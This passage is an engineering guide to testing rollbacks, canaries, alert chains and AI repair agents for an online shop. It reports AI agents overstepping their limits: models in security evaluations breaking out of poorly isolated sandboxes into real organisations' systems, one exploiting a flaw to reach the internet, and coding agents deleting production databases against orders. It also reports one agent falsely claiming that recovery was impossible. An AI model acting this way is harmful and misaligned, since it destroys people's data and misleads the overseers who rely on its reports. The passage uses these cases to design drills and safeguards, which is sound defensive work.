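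Hochstein (2018) writes in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* that injecting too much failure hurts customers needlessly, while injecting too little can't show whether there is a problem. With 0.5% of traffic, the canary handles 300 requests a minute, so three errors are enough to reach the 1% limit. Ordinary errors alone would reach it in about one in 28 ten-minute canaries. The shop would also need 100 minutes to collect the 30,000 requests it now gets in ten. A small share of traffic is therefore fine for testing whether the trigger reacts to a severe fault, but poor for finding the weakest fault it can catch.

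A tester can use synthetic traffic to test rollback without making real customers' orders fail. The tester sends orders from test accounts to the live canary and makes the patch fail only those orders. Many teams exclude test accounts from their error rates, so the tester must confirm that the rollback trigger counts them before trusting the result. The orders must also use test cards. Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system can end with a card company charging real customers.

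Basiri said at QCon San Francisco (2017) that his team at Netflix first injected failures into its own devices while they were connected to the production system, and moved on to customers only if those devices kept working. The shop could similarly start with test accounts, then use 0.5% of customers, and go to 5% only for questions that need more traffic to answer.

### Microsoft's record on real releases

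Microsoft's Gandalf shows how an automatic monitor performs on real faults rather than injected ones. It forecasts the normal number of each type of error from the previous 30 days and looks for values more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then has to work out which release is responsible, and Azure has more than 300 releases a day.

Gandalf treats errors that begin soon after a release as evidence against the release, and errors that were already happening as evidence in its favor. It also checks whether the errors are concentrated on the machines that received the release. Without this check, a much smaller share of its alarms were correct. If the damage is large enough, Gandalf stops the release and notifies the team that owns it. Its record is therefore evidence of how well it detects bad changes, but little evidence of how reliably the old version can be restored.

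Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in 2018 in software on the machines that run customers' programs. They also report that 92.4% of its alarms for this software were correct and that it missed no high-impact outages, though it may have missed smaller faults.

For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 releases to individual regions. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report its recall, the share of real faults caught, as 99.8%, but with 37 faults caught and two missed, recall is 94.9%. The higher figure is close to the share of all releases in which Gandalf missed nothing, which would be high even for a poor monitor because most releases are harmless.

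These are Microsoft's own figures, and even the lower one counts only the faults that somebody eventually noticed. Injecting faults avoids this problem because testers know which faults they injected. But they can inject only the failures they think of. Netflix once tested how its systems handled errors from a particular service, and they coped well. Later, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, which caused an incident.

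The two faults that Gandalf missed would be good ones to inject in a drill. In one case the logs were incomplete, and in the other the faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error. New types of error are another weak point. Developers can tell Gandalf which errors matter most, and when Li and colleagues removed these settings for new types of error, recall fell by 73%. A repair agent that writes new code is likely to produce errors the trigger has no settings for, so the tester should include a fault that produces a new error message.

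Some faults, like the slow connection leak, appear only after a short canary has ended. Machines began to crash 24 to 72 hours after one update to Azure's network software. Gandalf caught this because it makes one decision in about five minutes and another in about three hours, and continues monitoring for weeks. If the shop's team adds a slower monitor, that monitor needs a separate drill with a patch that starts to fail after a day.

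### False rollbacks

When a trigger reverses a good repair, it brings back the original outage. Suppose 5% of all checkout requests are failing and a patch fixes the problem, but the trigger wrongly removes the patch after it has reached every server. If the team takes ten minutes to restore it, another 30,000 requests will fail.

False rollbacks can easily outnumber correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 repairs raise the error rate to 0.15% and the rest are harmless, the comparison at the 5% level reverses about 11 of the bad ones and 49 of the harmless ones, so more than four in five rollbacks are mistakes. Adding metrics causes more false rollbacks. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen, but a trigger that tests twelve independent metrics at the 5% level will reverse 46% of harmless changes.

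Engineers who see many false rollbacks stop trusting the trigger. Google warns that they may ignore or disable a noisy canary. At Microsoft, a team once asked to override Gandalf's correct decision to stop a release because, in the team's experience, such errors were unrelated to its software. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team then found a real fault.

Real errors also often come in clusters, which the calculation above does not account for. At Netflix, one malfunctioning device that kept retrying a failed request could noticeably raise the error count of its whole group, so Basiri and colleagues had to substantially raise the error threshold for their automatic stop. In the shop, a single customer who retries an expired card 20 times during the canary would raise its count from 30 errors to 50, enough to trigger the rollback of a harmless change. Counting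 affected customers instead of failed requests would prevent this.

The best way to measure false rollbacks is to release the version that is already running as if it were a change. Customers get no new code, so the tester can repeat this a hundred times. A rollback system that tests at the 5% level should reverse about five of these releases. If it reverses fifteen, the errors are probably clustered, or the canary servers differ from the control servers.

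Repairs pose a further problem that ordinary releases don't, because the control group is also broken during an outage. If a repair cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, a system that rolls back whenever errors exceed 1% will undo it even though it helped. A system that compares the repair with the control group will keep it, but would also keep a repair that fixed the outage completely and introduced a new fault affecting 2% of requests. The tester can plant a 5% outage in staging and then release a complete repair, a partial one, and one that adds a new fault. The team has to decide beforehand which of these repairs should stay.

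The acceptable number of false rollbacks depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Li and colleagues found that teams with few engineers wanted only reliable alarms, while teams with critical services would rather investigate false alarms than miss a fault. When Microsoft had to update millions of machines quickly against the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, it set Gandalf to catch as many faults as possible and had enough engineers to check every alarm.

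### Testing the isolation of the drill

A drill in staging is safe only if staging is separate from the outside world. In 2026, several AI companies found that some tests of their models were not as isolated as they had supposed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models got into the systems of three real organizations.

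Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, knew about the open connection. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure of a separate break-out prompted a review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that incidents disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from the same issue.

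Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have exposed the problem sooner. For a repair drill, the tester should try each route from the repair agent's environment and account. The routes might lead to an outside web server run by the tester, a decoy record in the production database, the card company and the public sites from which programs download software. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log. The tester then repeats the attempts from a machine that has access, where they should succeed. Without this second check, a mistake in the test itself could look like good isolation.

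A test can also affect a real system if a fictional name matches a real one. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one when it couldn't reach its intended target. A staging system can avoid this overlap by using names ending in ".test", which the internet's naming rules reserve so that nobody can register them.

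Telling the agent that it is in a closed environment doesn't replace a barrier, and may make an open connection more dangerous. Anthropic's models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. A repair agent that believes it is working on a copy might delete a database it would have left alone in production. The tester also can't count on the agent to notice the mistake and stop. In all four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognized that its target was real and carried on, while a newer internal model stopped once it reached that conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these few cases weren't a controlled comparison.

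The tester should keep a record of the configuration for every drill. If someone discovers an open connection three months later, the tester can use the record to identify which drills it affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* makes this point about outside testing firms. The record should also include the date of each isolation test, the person responsible and the result. When Irregular published its corrective measures, a critic named Woodward complained to The Record that they lacked such details and that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

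An AI agent may open a route to the internet that was closed when the drill began. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* recounts that in the earlier OpenAI case, nobody had left a connection open, but the model found a flaw in a file store attached to its environment and used it to reach the internet. A drill that involves an AI agent therefore also needs to abort on any connection to an address outside an approved list. The tester can check this abort condition by making one such connection before the agent starts and confirming that the drill ends immediately.

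## Checking that a rollback restored the system

After the trigger fires, the release system restores the old version and logs "rollback succeeded", which means only that its commands ran without an error. The old code may now be running on a changed database, or a job that the faulty patch scheduled may still run.

Two studies of controllers show how little can be learned from logs. A controller is a program that keeps comparing a system's actual state with the state its owner has declared, and corrects any difference. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run services across large numbers of servers, relies on controllers. To roll back, an engineer declares the old state again, and the controllers must then restore it.

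*Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes Sieve, a tool that crashes a controller, feeds it outdated information or hides events from it, then compares the result with an undisturbed run. Sieve found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers. Comparing states exposed 45 of them, and errors in the logs exposed five. The first figure overstates how well comparing states works, because the researchers could count only bugs that one of their own checks had found. But a team that relied on logs would have missed 41 of these bugs.

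*Acto* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven controllers by having each move a system from one state to another, and back again whenever a change failed. It found 56 bugs. In 32 of them, the system ended in the wrong state and nothing reported an error. In ten others, the system couldn't recover, even after a restart or new instructions.

### Comparing the state before and after

For the checkout service, the tester can verify a rollback like this:

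1. Before the injection, record versions and configuration as in a pre-release drill, and add the database format, each account's permissions, the length of each queue and the list of scheduled jobs. Keep the record where neither the repair agent nor the rollback can change it.
2. Place a test order, inject the faulty change, and place a second test order on the faulty version.
3. Let the rollback run and wait for the system to settle.
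4. Ask each server which version and configuration it is running. The release system's own list may leave out a server that was offline during the rollback and came back with the faulty version.
5. Compare the database format, and check that orders from before the injection haven't changed.
6. Compare permissions. The faulty patch may have given the repair agent's account access to the tax service.
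7. Compare queues and scheduled jobs. The faulty version may have left messages that the old version can't read, or paused the nightly job that pays suppliers.
8. Place a third test order, then look up and refund all three.

The comparison should cover far more than the obvious fields. In one of Sieve's tests, a database controller failed to create a security certificate after a crash, and the database's servers fell back to unencrypted communication without an error message. None of the controller's own 71 tests checked for the certificate. Gu and colleagues found that the existing tests of four controllers checked between 0.24% and 10.9% of the fields that describe the system's state.

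The tester also needs to wait for the system to settle, because a comparison during the rollback will show differences that are about to disappear. The systems in Gu and colleagues' study took between one second and ten minutes to settle. Their tool restarts a timer at every event and compares states only when the timer runs out. In a live shop, events never stop for long enough, so the tester can restart the timer only for server and configuration changes, then compare again the next day to catch the effects of scheduled jobs.

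A system can also do damage on the way to the right state. One controller in Sun and colleagues' study wrongly deleted and then recreated the proxy that passes requests to a database. The final state was correct, but customers couldn't have reached the database in between. Sieve caught the bug by counting two creations and one deletion of the proxy, instead of the single creation in a normal run. Such counts exposed 17 bugs that a comparison of final states had missed.

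### Differences that should be there

Suppose customers place 12,000 legitimate orders during a two-minute drill, with one checkout request in ten completing an order. If the tester then restored the database from a copy made before the drill, it would match its pre-drill state exactly, but all 12,000 orders would be lost.

For live data, the tester therefore checks rules instead of looking for an exact match. Each new order should match one payment, and stock should have fallen by the number of items sold. Some technical details will also differ, such as timestamps and network addresses. The tester can identify these by releasing and rolling back a harmless change several times and noting what varies. Sun and colleagues similarly repeated their undisturbed runs. They ignored the values that varied but still checked that each field existed, and only 8 of Sieve's 227 alarms were false.

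A fault can go undetected in any value the tester ignores. If the number of servers varies between 18 and 22, the tester should check that it stays in that range instead of ignoring it.

### When the code goes back but the database doesn't

Suppose the old checkout code stores a total of $49.99 as 4,999 cents. To fix a rounding error, the repair agent writes a patch that stores totals in dollars, as 49.99. The patch keeps using cents during its canary, then converts all the stored totals and switches to dollars once it is on every server. Half an hour later, a memory leak triggers a rollback, which restores the old code but leaves the stored totals in dollars.

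The old code reads 49.99 as a number of cents and rounds it to 50, so a customer who returns a $49.99 item gets 50 cents back. Nothing crashes, so the error rate stays at 0.1%, and every server's version and configuration match the record. Even the third test order works, because the old code writes 4,999 and reads 4,999 back. The problem shows up in the refunds for the first two test orders and in the database format, which now has decimals where it used to have whole numbers.

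Multiplying every total by 100 would correct the older orders but corrupt the newer ones. If nobody notices for 20 minutes, the old code adds another 120,000 orders in cents, and the multiplication would turn a $49.99 order among them into a $4,999 one. Choosing which totals to convert by timestamp isn't fully reliable, because servers don't all roll back at the same moment. Storing a format label with each total is safer.

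A better patch would have added a second column for dollars and written to both columns until nobody needed the old version. To test this, the tester releases the patch in staging, lets the conversion finish, rolls back the code and refunds orders from before, during and after the release. The pipeline should also reject patches that convert a column in place, which the tester can check by injecting one.

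### What a rollback can't reverse

Returning to the old code doesn't undo what the faulty code has already done elsewhere. Each of these effects needs its own remedy and its own test:

| Effect | Alternative to rollback | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | A snapshot that the repair agent's account can't delete | Delete a decoy database and restore it |
| Converted data | The old format kept alongside the new one | Roll back after a conversion and refund an old order |
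| Messages sent | A short delay before sending, and approval for large batches | Queue 1,000 messages to test addresses, roll back, and count how many leave |
| Payments made | A refund, and approval above a set amount | Lose the reply to a test payment, then count charges and refunds |
| Passwords or keys changed | The old one kept valid until the new one works everywhere | Change a test password, roll back, and see whether the service can log in |
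| Wrong values in a cache | Clearing the affected entries | Cache a wrong price, roll back, and read the price as a customer |

A refund is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. The customer may still have been overdrawn for a day. Compensation is also difficult when nobody knows whether the original action took place. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI agents recover from faults in the middle of a task, gives the example of a payment company that charges a card, but its reply is lost and the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it cancels the order, the customer has paid for nothing.

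The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique identifier, so that the payment company can recognize a repeated request and ignore it. In the drill, the tester blocks the reply to a test payment. The payment company's records should then show one charge if the order stands, or one charge and one refund if the agent canceled it.

A rollback can itself cause an outage if the faulty patch changed a password. For example, if the patch replaced the database password, restoring the old configuration brings back a password that the database no longer accepts. If the patch wrote a key into a log that outsiders can read, the team has to issue a new key even after the rollback.

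Some actions have no good remedy, such as emailing 50,000 customers that their orders are canceled. The pipeline should require a person's approval before sending such an email. The tester can inject one addressed to test accounts, once with an engineer who refuses approval and once with nobody responding. The email shouldn't be sent in either case.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an application. It did so during a code freeze, despite orders to change nothing. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) attributes the false statement to the agent and reports that Replit's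 chief executive promised to separate development and production databases automatically.

A team should therefore test an agent's claim that recovery is impossible, just as it would test a claim of success. It also needs to know what a rollback reverses. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback covers database changes and the conversation with the AI as well as the code. That helps to recover deleted data, but in a shop's database it would also remove legitimate orders placed since the restore point.

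PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a much harder recovery. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent at his company, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in staging. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database with a single command. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

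The volume's backups were on the same volume, and according to Crane they were lost with it. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. Thirty hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Railway's account differs on the backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He reports that Railway eventually recovered all the data, but doesn't specify which copy it used. Even on this account, Crane couldn't reach the recent backups when he needed them. A drill should count a backup only if the team can restore it within the downtime the business can tolerate.

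Restoring the three-month-old copy also left newer customers without accounts at PocketOS, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them. After restoring an old copy of its orders, the shop would likewise have to compare them with its payment company's records and rebuild any that were missing.

Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that "A backup you have never restored is unverified." A tester can check a backup by filling a decoy volume with 1,000 known orders, backing it up, and deleting the volume with whatever credentials the repair agent can find. The tester then restores the orders and records how long the restore takes and how many orders are missing. At PocketOS, this drill could have exposed both the token's excessive permissions and the trouble with the backups.

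The tester should delete the volume in the same way an agent would. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that such deletions were permanent. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

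Testers also need to check that an undo period works. In another forum thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer couldn't get data off a deleted volume because Railway freezes volumes during the 48-hour undo period. Restored data may also end up in a different place. Railway creates a new database service when it restores a database to a chosen moment, so the tester has to check that the shop's servers use the new service and not the damaged original.

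### STRATUS and its undo agent

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is an AI repair system designed around undo. It permits only changes that it can reverse. It blocks other actions or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps a list of its changes, and a separate agent can undo them in reverse order.

The system follows a rule called transactional non-regression, which is meant to ensure that a repair never leaves things worse than before. STRATUS first saves the current state and calculates its severity:

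Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy servers

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS then runs at most 20 commands and recalculates the severity. If it has risen, the undo agent restores the saved state. In one example from the paper, a repair installs a bad version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair, which returns the severity to 15. Each repair therefore ends at or below the severity it started from, so no series of repairs can end above the original level.

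This proof assumes that undo restores the saved state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. A drill has to test the first assumption. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the time during a repair. In another example, an upgrade shuts down every copy of a service, and the severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. The rise to 22 doesn't affect the proof because no other agent sees it, but customers would notice the outage. The severity score also excludes damage that sets off no alert. STRATUS would probably keep the patch that applies a coupon twice, because the severity would stay the same.

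Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark. It solved three when it could retry but not undo its changes, and two when it had only one attempt per problem. The sample is small, but the results support the researchers' view that a failed repair makes the next attempt harder.

The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but it solved eight of them by restarting programs, which made the injected fault disappear because the benchmark didn't recognize the restarted copy. Real faults often survive a restart. A rollback usually also restarts servers, so the tester should first restart them without rolling back and confirm that the injected fault is still there.

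These benchmarks are also far from production conditions. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that every production report on AI agents for cloud operations came from the company that built the agent, with no independent replication.

### Automation that works against the rollback

A rollback removes the faulty repair but not the fault that the repair was meant to fix. The alert fires again, and the repair agent may reach the same diagnosis and submit the same patch. Suppose each round of patch and rollback causes 475 failed requests, as in the earlier drill. With a new round every 15 minutes, 1,900 requests fail every hour, even though each rollback works.

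The pipeline needs a list of rolled-back changes, so that it can block them if the agent submits them again, and a limit on attempts, after which it pages a person. The list must be stored where the rollback can't erase it, because if a rollback also erases the agent's conversation, as Replit's does, the agent may have no record that its patch failed. To test this, the tester plants a fault in staging that persists after a rollback, replaces the agent's patch with a bad one, and lets the agent continue after the rollback. The tester then submits the same bad patch with one variable renamed, because a list that compares only the text of patches will let it through.

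An agent can also act on an old instruction. Sun and colleagues deleted a MongoDB database and then created a new one with the same name. When they connected the database's controller to a server with outdated information, the controller read the old deletion order again and deleted the new database. It should have checked the database's unique identifier instead of its name. After the system has recovered, the tester can resend an old incident message to the repair agent and check that the agent changes nothing.

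Two controllers can also undo each other's work. If the repair agent rolls back the servers but the faulty patch is still in the main copy of the code, a controller that keeps the servers matched to the main copy will install the patch again. STRATUS avoids such conflicts among its own agents by letting only one make changes at a time, but that doesn't stop other software from undoing a repair. To test for a conflict, the tester rolls back a faulty change in staging with every controller running, then logs each change to the affected settings and the program that made it. The log should cover several cycles of the slowest controller. The drill has failed if a setting returns to its faulty value.

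Each drill tests only one sequence of events. *Kivi* (2023) argues that testing can't adequately cover Kubernetes controllers, because they act on shared resources in no fixed order. It presents a tool that instead checks whether a system could reach a state its users have ruled out. Without such a tool, the tester can repeat the drill while delaying a different controller each time.

A rollback may restore a version that is itself bad. A team might have marked it as known-good after a ten-minute canary that was too short to reveal a leak, or one of its certificates may have expired since. In staging, the tester can mark a version with an expired certificate as known-good and trigger a rollback. Health checks should reject the restored version, and the pipeline should then try an older one or page an engineer rather than switch back and forth between two bad versions.

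Finally, a rollback may depend on the broken component. Gu and colleagues found 630 settings where a user's mistake could put a system into an error state. In over 35% of these cases, a rollback couldn't repair the damage. Many controllers wait for the system to become stable before they accept a new instruction, which prevents conflicts in normal use but also blocks the rollback that would make the system stable again.

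The shop's rollback might need the login service, the internal network and the store that holds old versions of the code. In staging, the tester disables one of these at a time and starts a rollback each time. The rollback should either work without the missing part or page an engineer who has another way to restore the old version.

The rollback program can also crash halfway. Sun and colleagues crashed a controller between two steps of enlarging a storage volume. After restarting, the controller treated the completed first step as the whole job and never finished enlarging the volume. For another controller, the dangerous gap between two steps lasted only about 0.7 milliseconds, so random crashes would almost never have hit it. The tester should therefore stop the rollback after each step in turn, restart it, and compare the result with the record from before the injection.

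## Testing detection and alerts with planted events

If a rollback crashes halfway, the checkout service depends on the on-call engineer, who can help only if an alert reaches them. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, another chapter of its handbook, defines an alert as a notification meant for a person to read. The most urgent kind is a page, which goes to a pager or phone and interrupts the engineer, even during sleep.

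### From fault to action

An alert has six steps. The monitoring system measures the fault, a rule compares the measurement with a limit and fires, the alerting software sends a message, a paging service delivers it, the engineer acknowledges it, and the engineer acts. The tester can plant an event at each of them:

| Step | Planted event | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fault measured | Make orders from test accounts fail | The error count rises by the right number |
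| Rule fires | Write a false error rate of 5% into the monitoring data | The rule's status changes to "firing" |
| Message sent | Give the alerting software a ready-made alert | It sends a message to the checkout team |
| Message delivered | Send a test message through the paging service | The phone rings |
| Person acknowledges | Page the engineer on call | An acknowledgment within five minutes |
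| Person acts | Stage an incident that the repair agent can't fix | The engineer stops the agent and restores checkout by hand |

A planted event tests only the steps that come after it. If the error counter is broken, a false error rate written directly into the monitoring data still sets off the alert rule, and the page arrives on time. False data can also set off the repair agent or a rollback trigger, so the tester pauses both or writes the data under the name of a test service.

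Testing each step separately doesn't test the connections between steps. Suppose the rule labels its alerts "checkout-service", but the alerting software pages the engineer only for alerts labeled "checkout". The rule fires correctly, and a ready-made test alert labeled "checkout" reaches the right phone, so both steps pass. But a real alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. To find this mistake, the tester has to plant a fault that triggers the rule and check whether the engineer is paged.

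Alerts that pass an end-to-end test under normal conditions can still fail during an outage. Allawala explains in *Monitoring reliably at scale* that Airbnb's monitoring used to run on the same servers and network as the services it monitored, so an outage could have silenced the alerts about it. Airbnb moved the monitoring to separate servers and gave it its own network route. The shop can check for the same problem in staging by cutting off the checkout service's network and seeing whether the alert still arrives.

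Google recommends putting more effort into detecting symptoms, such as failed payments, than causes, such as a full database. To test an alert on failed payments, the tester can therefore plant several causes, including some that nobody considered when writing the alert. One of the faults should return a success message with the wrong content, such as a confirmation page for an empty order. An error counter can't detect this fault, but a program can if it places a test order every minute and checks the confirmation.

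### Twenty planted events

Netflix uses controlled failures to check whether its alerts fire, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Suppose the shop does the same and plants 20 faults over three months, each at the first step. "Detected" here means that the monitoring system measured the fault and the rule fired:

| Stage reached | Events | Lost since the previous stage | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
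| Planted | 20 | – | – |
| Detected | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Message sent | 17 | 1 | 94% |
| Message delivered | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Acknowledged in time | 13 | 3 | 81% |

Only 13 of the 20 faults, or 65%, were acknowledged in time, although no stage lost more than a fifth of the events that reached it. The largest loss was at the stage where an engineer answers the page. If the shop pages a second engineer whenever the first doesn't answer, and the second also answers 81% of the time, the share acknowledged in time rises to about 77%, provided there is still time for the second page. Perfect detection would raise it to only 72%. With so few events, though, the difference between three losses at one stage and two at another could easily be chance, so the team should look into all seven losses.

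The 65% is also an upper limit on how often someone dealt with the fault in time, because an engineer can acknowledge a page without acting on it.

The tester should record the time at every stage. PagerDuty (2026), which delivers such pages, counts a notification against its service target if it takes more than five minutes. A page could meet that target and still leave the shop's engineer only a few seconds of a five-minute deadline.

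The drill needs harmless controls too, such as a ten-second burst of errors that ends by itself.

### Harmless test files

The standard planted event for virus scanners is a harmless file that EICAR, a European antivirus institute, developed so that people could test scanners without using a real virus (*Download Anti Malware Testfile*). AMTSO, which sets standards for such tests, says in *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018) that the file is meant for checking whether a scanner is installed correctly and what happens when it finds a virus. Microsoft also recommends the file for checking that a computer reports to its central security service. This tests more of the alert chain than looking for a warning on the computer's own screen.

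The file can't measure how well a scanner detects new viruses, because manufacturers program their scanners to recognize it. Webroot, which sells antivirus software, compares the file to the test button on a smoke detector. The shop could similarly reserve a test product whose orders always fail and must always trigger a page. If the alert rule treats that product as a special case, a successful test is evidence that the later steps work, but not that the rule would detect real failed payments.

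These tests take little enough effort to run on a schedule. Mertens (2018), in *Are Your Hunting Rules Still Working?*, suggests that a security team look up a chosen internet address every month and check that this sets off its rule for suspicious lookups. He compares this to the fire alarm tests that large buildings in Belgium usually hold each month. One reader replied that his team had deliberately left its own security scans in the monitoring data, so every scan also tested the intrusion alarms.

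Regular tests also help a team decide which alert rules to keep. Google advises teams to consider removing alert configuration that they rarely exercise, which for some teams means less than once a quarter. Removing it keeps monitoring simple, but a rule for a rare disaster may be worth keeping even if it doesn't fire for years. Planting an event every quarter exercises the rule, so the team can judge it by whether it works and how much harm it could prevent.

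### Heartbeat alerts

An alert that isn't firing may be broken, so some teams add a heartbeat alert, which fires all the time, and an outside service notifies them if its messages stop. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* documents one for Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program. The messages may stop because of a wrong password, a wrong address or a firewall.

At Airbnb, a separate set of Prometheus servers monitors the monitoring system. Another set to monitor those servers would need monitoring too, so the team used a heartbeat instead. Allawala describes a rule that fires as long as the servers are collecting data properly. The alerting software sends the resulting messages to Amazon's cloud, where a separate alarm pages the engineer on call if the messages stop arriving. The outside service must not depend on the systems it monitors, so the shop should run it in a different data center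 from the checkout service.

The shop also has to choose how long a gap between messages to tolerate. If it sends one message a minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, an alarm set to go off after one missing message would give about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for five missing messages in a row would almost never cause a false alarm, and the shop would still learn of a failed alerting system within about five minutes. A heartbeat sent through FirstEnergy's alarm software could have exposed the software's stall in 2003.

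Heartbeats can also cover scheduled jobs. According to *Periodic Job Monitoring*, GitLab's ordinary alerts can detect a job that takes too long, but only if it has started. GitLab therefore uses an outside service that checks for a message from each job at set intervals. In the shop, this check would catch a faulty patch that paused the nightly payments to suppliers.

A heartbeat can keep arriving even when the alert limit for failed payments is set far too high or the engineer's phone is switched off. The alarm for a missing heartbeat may itself be broken, so the tester should stop the heartbeat and check that an engineer is paged.

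### Replaying alert rules on past data

A team can also run a new rule on old measurements to see when it would have fired. Airbnb's *It Wasn’t a Culture Problem* describes a system that does this for hundreds or thousands of rules at once. Engineers often used to run a new rule beside the old one for weeks before they trusted it, but they can now compare the two in an afternoon. Airbnb used the system while moving 300,000 alerts to Prometheus, and says it cut alert noise across the company by 90%.

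A team can't learn from the noise figure whether the new rules also lost real alerts. To find out, it needs a list of past incidents with their start times. If the shop had 12 checkout outages last year, the tester can replay each one to see whether the new rules would have caught it and how quickly. Old data contains only faults that have already happened, so the tester should also add invented ones, such as a copy of a normal day's data with a slow rise in failed payments.

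The replay must also process the data the way the live rule would. Airbnb found that ordinary graphing tools average measurements over longer periods, which can hide a short spike that would have set off an alert. In Airbnb's own simulator, if one rule uses figures that another calculates and an engineer changes both at once, the first change isn't carried through to the second. Airbnb warns engineers when it detects this, and they have to test the changes one after the other. A replay ends when the rule fires, so it can't reveal that an alert would go to the wrong phone number.

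### Checks that AI agents write for themselves

A team might also ask an AI agent to write checks for its own software. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well this works in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. AI agents wrote programs for five tasks: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated web service that needs more or fewer servers as traffic changes, and AppWorld, where a program compiles a daily report from several apps. The agents ran their programs, studied the failures and revised the code until the scores were high. Many were also told to write runtime checks, which test at every step whether the conditions the program relies on still hold.

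The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment, for example by swapping the up and down controls in Seaquest or making new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three. They counted a failure if the program kept less than half of its original score, and a miss if its checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten test runs. These are the results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and the strongest in the study:

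| Task | Failures | Missed by the agent's checks | Missed by a rule on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Web service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not applicable |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of successes in a run, such as rescued divers, falls below half of the program's usual average. It works only where the program can measure its own results, so it doesn't work for AppWorld programs, which can't check whether their reports are correct.

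A correct check can miss a total failure if the event it checks never happens. In the game Seaquest, a submarine picks up divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers changed the game so that divers swam away from the submarine. The submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test, and rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero without an alarm. The shop would have the same problem if it checked that every submitted payment gets a reply and a faulty patch removed the "Pay" button. An alert on a drop in completed payments would detect the failure.

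The agents could usually fix the failures that their checks had missed. Cao and colleagues called Codex back without telling it what had changed, and it repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld. These totals include programs that had no checks at all. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, mostly failed to repair the web service, so better alerts would have helped them much less.

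To estimate how much the missing alarms reduced performance, the researchers pieced together ten-day runs of Seaquest from recorded results, with the change made before the fourth day. Failing programs reached 35% of their normal total if the agent was never called back, 46% if their own checks called it, and 86% if it was called on the day of the change. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks would have added only one percentage point.

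The instructions caused much of the problem. The Seaquest instructions didn't mention that the program would later run alone or that an alarm would call the agent back. The researchers added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check could call the agent back, and had Codex write new programs. The share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs included a deadline for making progress with rescues, which none of the programs written under the standard instructions had. Without those deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures. In AppWorld, the new programs requested the same information in different ways and compared the answers.

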